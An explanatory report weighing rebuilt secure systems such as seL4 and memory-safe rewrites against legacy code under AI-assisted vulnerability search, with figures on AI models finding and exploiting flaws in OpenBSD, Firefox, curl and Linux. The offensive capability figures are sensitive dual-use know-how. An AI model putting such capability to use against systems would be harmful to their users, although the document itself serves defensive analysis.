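# Do clean-slate secure designs outlast legacy systems under sustained AI-assisted attack?

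## What a clean-slate design is and what it means to say that rebuilding resets the clock

A clean-slate design is a system or component that engineers build anew with security as a main aim, instead of patching an existing one. A legacy system is software or hardware in wide use whose design predates the protections now available. Security engineers disagree about how much rebuilding improves security. Some hold that a good design rules out whole classes of flaw for as long as the system lasts. Others hold that rebuilding does little more than reset the clock, meaning that the new system seems safer only until attackers have studied it as long as they studied the old one.

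AI-assisted search, the use of AI models by attackers or defenders to find security flaws, made the disagreement urgent in 2026. That April, Anthropic (2026) formed Project Glasswing with Apple, Google, Microsoft and other firms to secure critical software, because it believed its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reshape cybersecurity. In *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 new entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where they could date the faulty code, severe flaws at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often as the year before. Few entries record which tool found the flaw, so nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI.

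Keeping the best models away from attackers delays them by only months. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, it built complete exploits about as often, in 12% of attempts against 14% for Mythos Preview. Attacks have not yet sped up to match. Lbath and colleagues found that the usual delay between a CVE entry and its appearance in the US government's list of exploited flaws has stayed at two to five days every year since 2022. Sustained AI-assisted attack is therefore still partly a forecast, and much of what engineers know about how systems would withstand it comes from defenders searching their own code.

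### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a program that someone can exploit to compromise the security of a computer system. An exploit is the input or program that does this. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had no days to fix it. The most valuable zero-days tend to be in the kernel, the core program of an operating system. The kernel allocates memory, controls the hardware and isolates running programs from each other, so an attacker who controls it controls the machine.

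A program is memory-safe if it cannot read or write memory outside what the system gave it. Most of today's systems software is written in C and C++, which leave memory safety to the programmer. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, enforces it except in code the programmer marks as unsafe. A program without memory safety may write past the end of a block of memory and overwrite whatever is next to it, and an attacker who can choose what it writes may be able to take over the program.

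A logic bug makes a program do the wrong thing without corrupting its memory. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, gives the example of a hospital database that should show its records only to doctors with US citizenship, but whose code also lets nurse practitioners see them. If nobody wrote that rule into the program, reading the code won't reveal the error. Saxe expects AI to find and fix memory flaws with little human help, but expects logic bugs like this one to keep requiring people who know the intended rule.

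Engineers mostly look for flaws by testing, which covers very few of a program's possible inputs. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, point out that a program which takes a megabyte of input has at least 10^1,000,000 possible inputs, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Formal verification instead uses a machine-checked mathematical proof that the code has a stated property for every input. The precise statement of that property is called the specification. A proof also rests on assumptions, such as correct hardware or correct boot code, and gives no protection where they fail. In Saxe's example, a program is proved to handle safe data safely, but it downloads its data from a trusted website that an attacker has taken over, so the system is open to attack even though the theorem is still true.

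The trusted computing base is the set of all parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure. On an ordinary desktop computer, it includes the whole kernel and every hardware driver loaded into it.

### Ways to rebuild

Engineers use "rebuild" to mean different things. One is a new architecture, which changes what the parts are and which of them must be trustworthy. For example, a designer may move drivers out of the kernel so that a flaw in a driver no longer gives an attacker control of the machine. This shrinks the trusted computing base. Engineers can get part of that benefit without starting again. In one study in the survey by Lbath and colleagues, stripping unneeded code from an existing kernel removed 50 to 85% of its attack surface.

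Another approach is to keep the architecture and interfaces but rewrite the C code in a safer language. IFP, a US think tank, proposes doing this on a large scale in the Great Refactor, which would use AI to translate key open-source libraries into Rust. Such a translation should remove memory flaws, but it carries over any design mistakes and can drop protections that the old code gained over time.

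A proof of correctness can improve what people know about the code while leaving the code itself much as it was, although Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod report that writing a precise specification tends to expose questions the original designers never settled. Until recently, proof was also very slow, and each of the successes they list took a substantial research group many years. Some projects combine these approaches, as the seL4 kernel does by joining a new architecture to a proof.

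### What "resetting the clock" could mean

The phrase covers several claims that need different evidence.

The equal-density claim is that new code has as many flaws per line as old code. Its classic source is Joel Spolsky's essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000), about Netscape's decision to rewrite its web browser from scratch. Spolsky argued that the ugly lines in an old program are mostly fixes for bugs that each took weeks of real use to discover, and that a team starting over will repeat most of the old mistakes and add new ones. Daniel Stenberg, the creator of curl, a file-transfer program written in C with some twenty billion installations, declined to rewrite it in any language for similar reasons, because a rewrite would bring numerous new problems and take years to become as solid. PentesterLab (2026), a security training firm, makes the same argument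 now that coding agents have cut the cost of a rewrite to almost nothing. It advises teams to turn every published vulnerability of the old program into a test, because the new version has probably lost some protection without anyone noticing.

These are the judgements of experienced people, and none includes a count of flaws per line. The closest available estimate suggests that the claim, if anything, understates how flawed new code is. Google (2024) estimated from the lifetimes of known vulnerabilities that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer of them per line than new code. If so, a rewrite in the same language starts with far more flaws per line than the program it replaces, and a rewrite in a safer language must cut flaws per line by the same factor just to match the old program on the day of release. Microsoft, however, once advised its reviewers to start with the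 oldest files, since age was the best single sign of flaws. Google's estimate is also limited because it is based on flaws found by 2024, which excludes the old, severe ones now surfacing.

The honeymoon claim is that new code looks safe only because attackers haven't studied it yet. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) gave the name "honeymoon" to the period between the release of software and the first discovery of a flaw in it. Its finding, as Schneier summarizes it in *Security Vulnerabilities of Legacy Code*, is that attackers are more likely to find vulnerabilities in older and more familiar code. If so, a young system's clean record is weak evidence that it is secure. Saxe repeats a comparison with fishing in a murky lake, where an empty net may mean that there are no fish or that the net is wrong. AI-assisted search makes the claim easier to test, because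 a defender can now run the same model, with the same budget, on an old system and its replacement. If unfamiliarity was the replacement's only protection, it should do no better than the old system.

According to the churn claim, a rebuild may start out cleaner but will not keep its lead, because every later change adds flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, observes that each fix may introduce a new problem, as do new features. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod expect AI to make matters worse, because easier coding leads to ever larger programs with more room for exploitable errors. Stenberg also proposes a good test of whether search tools are catching nearly everything: if they were, the flaws they find should soon all be recent, and the average age of new finds should fall towards zero. In curl, the average had not begun to fall by April 2026, though Stenberg warns that this is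 a single project. The result is also evidence against churn as the main source of trouble, at least in curl, since a flaw that has been in the code for years does not come from the latest change. Similarly, Ozment and Schechter found in *Milk or Wine* that 62% of the vulnerabilities reported in the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years were already there when the study began.

The class-removal claim, by contrast, is that some designs make a whole class of flaw impossible and keep it so. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor describes an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database query was open to injection, a flaw that lets a visitor's text run as a database command. The team wrote a single function that handled queries safely, moved every query to it instead of inspecting each one, and added an automatic check to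 reject any code that bypassed it. Thousands of vulnerabilities disappeared within a week or two and did not come back. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, puts memory-safe languages in the same category and concedes that some flaws can't be removed this way, but counts six of the ten leading causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 among those that can. The application was a legacy system and remained one, so removing a class of flaw does not always require a clean-slate design.

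Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes the strongest claim, describing proving a system correct as "the last patch you need". Galois works in formal verification, so it has an interest in the answer, and the phrase leaves out the assumptions on which any proof rests. The evidence for memory-safe languages is better. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 defences and found strong support only for these languages. That support comes mainly from Android, where memory flaws fell from 76% of all vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. They found no test of any of the 15 defences against an attacker equipped with AI.

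How many vulnerabilities remain after a class is eliminated depends on the program. People often estimate that memory flaws make up about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Stenberg reviewed curl's first 150 vulnerabilities and found that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 61 of them (about 41%), including 22 of the 43 rated high or critical (about 51%). A Rust version of curl with no memory flaws would still have had the other 89. A new language can also introduce flaws of its own. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) gives the example of Java, which removed direct manipulation of memory addresses but introduced vulnerabilities in the way programs rebuild objects from stored data.

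### A simple model of flaws coming and going

A small equation helps to keep these claims apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not describe any real system. Let N be the number of undiscovered flaws in a system, a the number that developers add each year, and λ the yearly rate at which people discover those that remain, with every discovery leading to a fix. Then

dN/dt = a − λN

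The number of undiscovered flaws stops changing when flaws are found as fast as they are added, which happens at N = a/λ. Suppose developers add 20 flaws a year and λ is 0.25, so that a flaw lasts four years on average. The number then settles at 80. If AI raises λ to 1, the average life drops to one year and the number settles at 20. Suppose a rebuild then cuts the additions to 2 a year.

| Undiscovered flaws in the long run | Slow search (λ = 0.25) | AI-assisted search (λ = 1) |
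|---|---|---|
| Legacy system (a = 20) | 80 | 20 |
| Rebuilt system (a = 2) | 8 | 2 |

Yearly discoveries are λN. Whatever the value of λ, in the long run they equal a, the number of flaws developers create each year, which is 20 for the legacy system and 2 for the rebuilt one. Faster search shortens the life of each flaw, so fewer remain at any moment, but every new flaw is still open to attack until somebody finds it. Long-run yearly discoveries fall only if developers create fewer flaws.

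In the model, when λ jumps from 0.25 to 1, the legacy system still holds 80 flaws, so the discovery rate rises from 20 a year to 80, then falls to about 42 after one year and 23 after three. The 2026 surge may be a similar backlog being cleared. Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles Linux kernel security reports, said in the spring that he hoped so, and rgmoore (2026) discussed his remark in *Significant raise of reports* on the news site LWN. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that flaws are running out, and they leave open whether flaws are sparse enough for search to exhaust them.

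Each claim about rebuilding becomes a statement about one of the quantities. If the equal-density claim is right, the new system starts with a large N. Under the honeymoon claim λ is low at first, and few discoveries go together with many flaws. Churn means that a creeps back up after release. Class removal sets a to zero for one kind of flaw, and the existing stock then decays towards nothing, with a half-life of 2.8 years at λ = 0.25 and about eight months at λ = 1. In that case fast search and good design reinforce each other. Google's account of Android has the same form: once developers stop adding memory flaws, the old ones die out exponentially. (Google uses λ for the average life of a flaw. The 2.5 years in its simulation correspond to a rate of 0.4 here.)

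The equation leaves out a good deal, including who finds a flaw first, and it matters greatly whether that is an attacker or the maintainer. An older estimate was that other people rediscover fewer than 6% of privately held zero-days in a year. Willison (2026) quotes Tarreau as saying that duplicate reports of kernel bugs from different people now arrive daily, which had never happened before. When defenders and attackers use similar tools, a secret flaw probably stays secret for less time, whoever holds it.

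The equation also leaves out the time it takes to write and install a fix. It counts a flaw as fixed on the day it is found, but outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports they received in bulk from the programmes that Lbath and colleagues examined. Organisations fully dealt with just 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, according to the telecoms company Verizon. The equation leaves out severity too, so a flaw that causes a harmless crash counts as much as one that lets an attacker take over the system. And with a constant λ, the last flaw is as easy to find as the first, whereas in the usual models of vulnerability discovery, as Clark and colleagues describe them, the easy flaws are found early and the rest get steadily harder to find.

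### How to compare one system with another

The number of flaws found is the simplest measure and the easiest to misread, because it grows with the size of the program and with how hard people looked. The class of each flaw is more informative. If a designer claims to have eliminated memory errors, no number of logic bugs refutes that claim, but one memory error inside the protected code does.

It also matters where the flaw was. It may have been in the rebuilt code itself, in a passage marked unsafe, in an old component that the new code still relies on, or in an assumption made in a proof. Lbath and colleagues note that formally verified systems have failed mostly at their interfaces with unverified parts. Such flaws do not show that the method failed, but they are just as useful to an attacker.

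The most relevant measure for AI-assisted search is the effort needed to find a flaw, including which model was used, how many hours it worked, how much it cost and how much human guidance it had. A system is harder to attack if finding a flaw takes a month of expert work than if a single prompt finds the same flaw.

The last measure is whether the flaw let the attacker take control of the program or only crash it. Anthropic grades its models on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does. In one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source software, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest tiers and reached the top tier ten times. Two earlier Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached the third tier once and went no higher.

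## Legacy code: how it aged before AI and what AI search found in 2026

People have already found and fixed many of the flaws in old software, which gives it an advantage over new software. Researchers were debating how much that advantage matters long before AI. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years. If so, patching barely reduces the number of flaws left, and engineers lose little by discarding an old program.

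### How old code aged before AI

In 2006 Ozment and Schechter tested whether security improves with age in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They started from version 2.3, released in May 1998, and traced 140 flaws reported over the next seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them. Most of the flaws were already in version 2.3, but at least 61% of the lines in the last version they studied had not changed since then, so old code had about the share of flaws expected from its size.

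Reports of old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. In a statistical model fitted to the gaps between reports, the rate fell from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. By the model's estimate, people had found 68% of the flaws in the 1998 code, which would leave about 40 undiscovered. Discovery was slow, since half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were looking or how hard, so part of the decline may only reflect less searching.

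The OpenBSD figures allow a rough test of the equal-density claim, that new code has as many flaws per line as old code. In the four years after its release, version 2.3 had 59 reported flaws in 10.1 million lines, or 5.8 per million. The code that developers added or changed in the next seven versions had 36 in 5.8 million lines, or 6.2 per million, again counting four years from each release. The densities are almost the same, but the comparison is imprecise. Renamed files inflated the count of new lines and made new code look cleaner than it was, while some of the additions were encryption software, which probably attracted extra attention. Still, the figures are some evidence for people who warn against rewrites, because OpenBSD's old code was slowly getting cleaner, and new code from the same careful developers started at about the flaw density the old code had earlier.

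Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both became more secure with age, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

Clark and colleagues studied how soon flaws are found after a release. They collected 700 releases of 38 popular programs and counted only flaws with a demonstrated working exploit. They said a release had a honeymoon if the wait for its first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. That was true of 431 releases, or 62%. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. The first wait was typically about one and a half times as long as the second, whereas the usual models predict a shorter first wait.

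The effect is weaker than it looks. If flaws were found at random and at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in half of all releases, so 62% is a modest excess. The honeymoon disappeared when Clark and colleagues accounted for releases that shipped with a flaw already public from an earlier version, as the typical ratio of the first wait to the second fell from 1.54 to 1.0.

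Clark and colleagues' findings about reused code are more useful for judging a rebuild. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a release was also present in earlier versions, so earlier scrutiny had missed it. When the first flaw was new to the release, the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high. They concluded that reusing mature code is riskier than engineers assume. A system built from scratch should therefore go longer than an ordinary new version before its first flaw is found, even if its code is no better.

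In their example of how this can mislead, Microsoft credited its new development process with a 45% improvement because people found 66 flaws in Windows Vista in its first year and 119 in Windows XP. But XP had been on sale for six years by then, and people had found only 28 flaws in its own first year. Comparing the two at the same age isn't entirely fair either, since more people were probably searching Windows for flaws by the time Vista came out.

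Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured how long flaws survive before a fix. For 5,914 CVE entries from 11 open-source projects, they used version history to estimate when the faulty code was added, and they checked the method against 1,171 flaws whose origin was known. Flaws lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from two years in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, to seven in OpenSSL, an encryption library. The lifetimes followed an exponential curve, as expected if every remaining flaw has the same chance of being found each year, however old it is. That chance is about 0.24 a year, close to the 0.25 for slow search in the simple stock-and-flow model.

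The average age of flaws when they were fixed also rose, by about 43 days each year. The curve stayed exponential and only stretched, whereas its shape should have changed if developers were adding fewer flaws and searchers were working through an old backlog. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws about as fast as people were fixing them, which is the churn claim. But they also found that in some projects, including Chromium, the code as a whole was ageing faster than the flaws people found in it, which suggests that the oldest parts were becoming clean.

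Alexopoulos and colleagues also checked whether fuzzing, an earlier kind of automated search, had emptied old code of flaws. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, and open-source projects widely adopted it around 2016. If fuzzing had cleared out the old memory flaws in Linux, their average lifetime should have risen for a while and then dropped. Instead, it moved much as it did for other flaws. The history of Linux's USB code may explain why. A researcher reported a batch of flaws there in 2017 and another in 2019, and then a different team with a new fuzzer found more. Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that calling code "already fuzzed" can be misleading.

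### What Mythos Preview found in April 2026

Twenty years after Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic ran about a thousand searches of its code with an AI model, for under $20,000 in total (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Each copy of the model got a one-paragraph request and a different file to focus on, then worked without human help. The searches started with the files most likely to contain flaws. A final copy filtered out trivial findings.

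The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. The faulty code dates from 1998, so it was present for nearly all of Ozment and Schechter's study, but nobody reported it. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of finding it is closer to the full $20,000 spent on all the runs. The searches also produced several dozen less serious findings.

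OpenBSD's developers, who are known for their care, had missed a remotely reachable flaw for 27 years, and a model found it for less than the price of a small car. But after a thousand attempts on this large legacy system written in C, the worst outcome was a crash. Carlini and colleagues do not report a way to take control of an OpenBSD machine.

FFmpeg, which much of the internet uses to process video, had a 16-year-old flaw that years of fuzzing and human review had missed. The original mistake dates from 2003 and was harmless until 2010, when developers reorganised the code and made it a vulnerability. Old code can contain mistakes that are harmless only because of the surrounding code, so a rewrite can make them dangerous. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important flaws, though Carlini and colleagues thought the 16-year-old one would be hard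 to exploit.

Mythos Preview improved on earlier models more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic gave its models Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control 29 more times. These exploits ran in a test setup without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines code from a web page, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to take over a user's computer.

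Those results concern flaws with a published fix, which remain dangerous until users install it. In one case, Mythos Preview used public information about fixed Linux flaws to take full control of a test machine in under a day, for less than $2,000. Such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks for each flaw. Carlini and colleagues therefore urged software users to install updates faster, and urged distributors not to hold security fixes for the next regular release.

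Anthropic did not release the model generally and instead used Project Glasswing to give selected companies and open-source developers a head start. The Linux Foundation handled access for open-source projects. But Daniel Stenberg of curl signed a contract, waited weeks for access, and eventually received a report that someone else had produced with the model.

Other AI tools were finding old flaws too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel*, Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori used the firm's own AI tool to find Copy Fail, a logic bug that had been in Linux since 2017. It let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine running any Linux distribution shipped since then. Developers had introduced the bug with a change meant to speed up encryption, and they fixed it by undoing that change.

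### Whether AI can search old code clean

If a program has a limited number of flaws and searching for them takes little effort, defenders might find them all. Old code would then become as safe as a rebuilt system, without the expense of rebuilding.

The largest AI search of legacy code so far was of Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes an automated system that prompts a model to look for a flaw in a given file and prove it with a test case. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423, all fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 high in severity. Two of the bugs Mozilla made public were 15 and 20 years old.

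Mozilla bases that rating on how the program crashes and generally doesn't build exploits to check, so the rating doesn't mean that each of the 180 could be used to take over a computer. Many of the published examples would work only if an attacker had already broken into the part of the browser that displays web pages.

One would expect a jump this large at the start of clearing a backlog. A later fall in discoveries, with the search kept at the same strength, would be evidence that the backlog is nearly gone, but one month's figures cannot show such a fall. Mozilla was pleased with the trend but wrote in May that it had not yet reached the bottom of the backlog. It also planned to have models check each change as it enters the code, which could reduce new flaws as well as old ones.

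In earlier years, several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox with variations on one technique. Mozilla responded by changing the design to block the technique in general, instead of fixing each reported bug separately. Its engineers saw in the logs of the AI search that the models had tried the technique many times and failed. As in the old web application that Gaynor describes, a design change removed a whole class of attack from a legacy system. In the same search, the models did get through RLBox, a layer that Mozilla had added to isolate outside libraries, so protective code needs to be searched for vulnerabilities too.

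curl is much smaller, with about 176,000 lines of C, and its maintainers publish enough to follow the search almost flaw by flaw. In the autumn of 2025, two AI tools, ZeroPath and AISLE, reported 809 possible problems, of which about 15% were real. Stenberg (2025), in the newsletter *Daniel's week*, thought that the easy fixes were mostly done and that returns were diminishing. By the following May, AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes.

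*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, when the project had expected many more. The curl security team reviewed them for some hours and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. Mythos reported no memory-safety flaws. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing, although he considered AI tools in general far better than any earlier kind of code analyser. A stronger model had followed several weaker ones and found almost nothing, which was good evidence that search could nearly exhaust the vulnerabilities in a small, well-maintained program.

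On June 24 curl released version 8.21.0 with fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any release. SecurityWeek reported that four were medium severity and 14 were low. AISLE (2026) had found six of them. One of the six, a mistake in how curl reuses connections, had been in the program since March 2001 and was the oldest vulnerability anyone had reported in curl. At least two of the six were memory errors, and the Mythos report had found no errors of that kind.

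The same thing happened again in the summer. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of August 14, 2026 reported no newly confirmed vulnerabilities that week. On August 24 he wrote that Mythos could not find any more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Within days AISLE had submitted 29 reports, and the curl team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort (2026) points out in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the empty results were public before AISLE began its search. AISLE sells this service, so it has a reason to advertise the comparison, but curl's maintainers decided which reports counted as vulnerabilities.

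Reports kept coming in the autumn. *curl 8.22.0* (Stenberg, 2026) listed ten new vulnerabilities for the September release, including AISLE's six. The next release was to fix 22, and the project brought it forward to October 14 because it considered one flaw rather significant (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). By October 24, the team had confirmed 13 more. On November 5, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities, which *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) described as a lot for a single message. Anthropic had rated 44 of them low and one medium.

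A clean scan by one tool is therefore weak evidence that a program has no bugs. Another tool, or the same company's tool three months later, may search differently and find bugs the first one missed. Users of fuzzers had already learned this from the USB code in Linux.

The low severity of the flaws found gives defenders more reason for hope. Nearly everything found in curl after the Mythos scan was minor, and Fort observes that the remaining flaws tend to sit in unusual configurations, where they can do little damage. In a program that gets this much attention, severe flaws may well run out before minor ones. That is uncertain, though, because the significant flaw in October turned up after a year of intensive AI search.

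According to Notebookcheck's *Bad Epoll*, Mythos examined about 2,500 lines of Linux kernel code and found a flaw that was hard to detect, but missed a more serious one in the same lines. The researcher Jaeyoung Chung found the second flaw and showed that it gives any local user full control of the machine, including on Android. Chung suggested two possible reasons for the miss. The flaw depends on very precise timing, which is hard to picture from reading the code. Also, after developers fixed the first flaw, the usual error detector mostly stopped detecting the second, so the model had no crash to guide it.

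Both errors came from a single change that developers made in 2023, although Bad Epoll, as Chung named the flaw, is sometimes grouped with the much older flaws found in 2026. Machines running the older 6.1 kernel series were never affected. Even a perfect search of the old code in 2022 would therefore not have protected anyone from Bad Epoll. The owners of a legacy system have to search it again after every change, for as long as they keep developing it.

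### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Clubic (November 2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which supplied the figures, attributes most of the rise to AI.

Large companies have kept pace to some degree. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026), more than in any full year before 2026. Mozilla needed code from over 100 people to get through its spring backlog and describes long days for everyone involved.

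Most open-source projects have nothing like those resources. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review in which VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. Anthropic had warned of this in April, when maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible vulnerabilities its model had found. Anthropic caused part of the delay by having professionals check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming maintainers.

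Some of those 4,866 reports may turn out not to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them, but the curl team accepted only one of the five findings in its first Mythos report. Outside reviewers often don't know which behaviour the maintainers intended and documented.

In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that understanding one report takes anywhere from hours to days, while the fix is usually quick. Better reports take longer to assess than bad ones and seldom include a fix, and several people running similar tools often report the same flaw. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects the advice to ignore AI-assisted reports because they are now typically accurate, and a real flaw endangers users regardless of who or what found it.

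In late October curl was receiving about ten reports a day. Stenberg announced in *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 that the project would from then on handle low- and medium-severity reports in public and keep only the serious ones private. This lets more people share the work, but it also lets attackers read about a minor flaw before users have the fix. Curl's team evidently thought this risk was smaller than the risk of falling further behind.

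Attackers have so far exploited about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck figures reported by Clubic, which is nearly the same share as before the surge. Most of the backlog will probably never hurt anybody, but at a constant share, the number of exploited vulnerabilities rises with the total. At 1.4%, 100,000 vulnerabilities would mean about 1,400 exploited ones, against fewer than 700 for 2025. If AI were mainly finding trivial flaws that no attacker would bother with, the share should have fallen. The figure covers only exploitation that somebody noticed, and some of this year's flaws may first be attacked later.

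### What a rebuilt system has to beat

A rebuilt system has to do better than a legacy system that has already been through AI search and repair. Comparing it with the Firefox of 2025, which had hundreds of undiscovered flaws, would make the test too easy.

Raw vulnerability counts are almost useless for comparing an old system with its replacement. The three curl releases between June and October fixed about 50 vulnerabilities, or roughly 280 per million lines of code. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than seven per million in OpenBSD over seven and a half years. The two projects count flaws differently, and the people searching curl in 2026 had much better tools, so the difference doesn't mean that curl is forty times as badly written. Even an equal search of the old system and its replacement needs more than one tool, because Mythos and Codex Security found no flaws in curl in the same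 week that AISLE found six.

About $20,000 of searching OpenBSD with Mythos Preview turned up a remote crash and several dozen lesser findings, but no reported takeover. A replacement that fares no better under an equal search has not justified the cost of building it. Beating the OpenBSD result may be harder than the builders of some newer designs expect, since Mythos Preview also found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language.

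Legacy systems can also adopt protections from newer ones. Mozilla closed off a whole route out of its sandbox without rewriting the browser, and AI-written proofs may similarly protect parts of old libraries. A replacement therefore has to improve on the old program as it would be with those protections added.

Old systems are weakest at repair. Before AI, a flaw in a large open-source project lasted about four years, and developers seem to have added new flaws as fast as they removed old ones. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but assessing them still depends on the few people who know the code. As in the stock-and-flow model, their workload shrinks in the long run only if developers create fewer flaws.

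## seL4: a kernel with a machine-checked proof

The developers of seL4 tried to avoid creating any flaws in the kernel, the part of an operating system where flaws do the most harm. seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves out everything that can run as an ordinary program, including drivers, file systems and networking. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers finished a machine-checked proof of its C code on July 29, 2009, when no other kernel had one. They published the code and proofs on July 29, 2014. Attackers have had twelve years since then to study the design, although far fewer people study seL4 than Linux.

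In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. Heiser, whose research group at UNSW Sydney created seL4, uses an old rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. By that rule, an unverified kernel of seL4's size would have 10 to 36 bugs, and a system of ten million lines would have at least 10,000. Much of seL4's advantage therefore comes from its small size rather than its proof. But a small kernel isn't enough, since researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems also based on microkernels.

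### The chain of proofs

The central proof establishes functional correctness. The specification describes how the kernel should respond to every request, and the proof shows that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. This also rules out memory errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory, because the specification doesn't allow them and the proof would fail if the code could make them. An engineer can therefore learn how the kernel behaves by reading the specification instead of the code.

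A kernel could match its specification and still be insecure if the specification permitted something harmful. Nobody can prove that a specification has every property people want, because those wishes are informal. seL4's developers instead proved that its specification has three specific properties. seL4's list of known caveats defines integrity as no write without authority and confidentiality as no read without authority. The third property, availability, means that one program can't deprive another of the resources it is entitled to.

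seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that gives a program specific rights over one object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program. A program can do nothing to an object without a capability for it. If a designer gives two untrusted programs each a channel to a firewall but no channel to each other, they can communicate only through the firewall, whatever code an attacker runs inside them.

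Availability depends on how seL4 handles memory. Most kernels keep a pool of memory for their own bookkeeping, which a hostile program can try to exhaust. seL4 has no such pool. At startup it gives all free memory to the first program, which shares it out. Any program that needs the kernel to keep records on its behalf must supply the memory from its own share, so it can exhaust only that share. A newer version of the kernel limits processor time in a similar way. For instance, it can limit a network driver to 2 microseconds in every 10, or a fifth of the processor's time.

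Processors don't run C directly, so seL4's code must first be compiled. The developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably many bugs, and which may interpret ambiguous C differently from the proof. A separate set of tools therefore proves that the compiled program has the same meaning as the C code in the proof. If GCC makes a mistake in the kernel, this check should fail. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on Heiser's blog, announced the result for RISC-V, the first 64-bit processor design to have such a proof. GCC 14.2 compiled one of seL4's calls wrongly on RISC-V, and the developers had to work around the error in 2026.

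Together, the proofs link the machine code to the C code, the C code to the specification, and the specification to the security properties. Whether seL4 is "verified", and how completely, depends on the processor and the build options. On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the proof of functional correctness in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality only in August 2026. The version of seL4 that limits processor time got its proof of functional correctness in June 2026, so far only on RISC-V.

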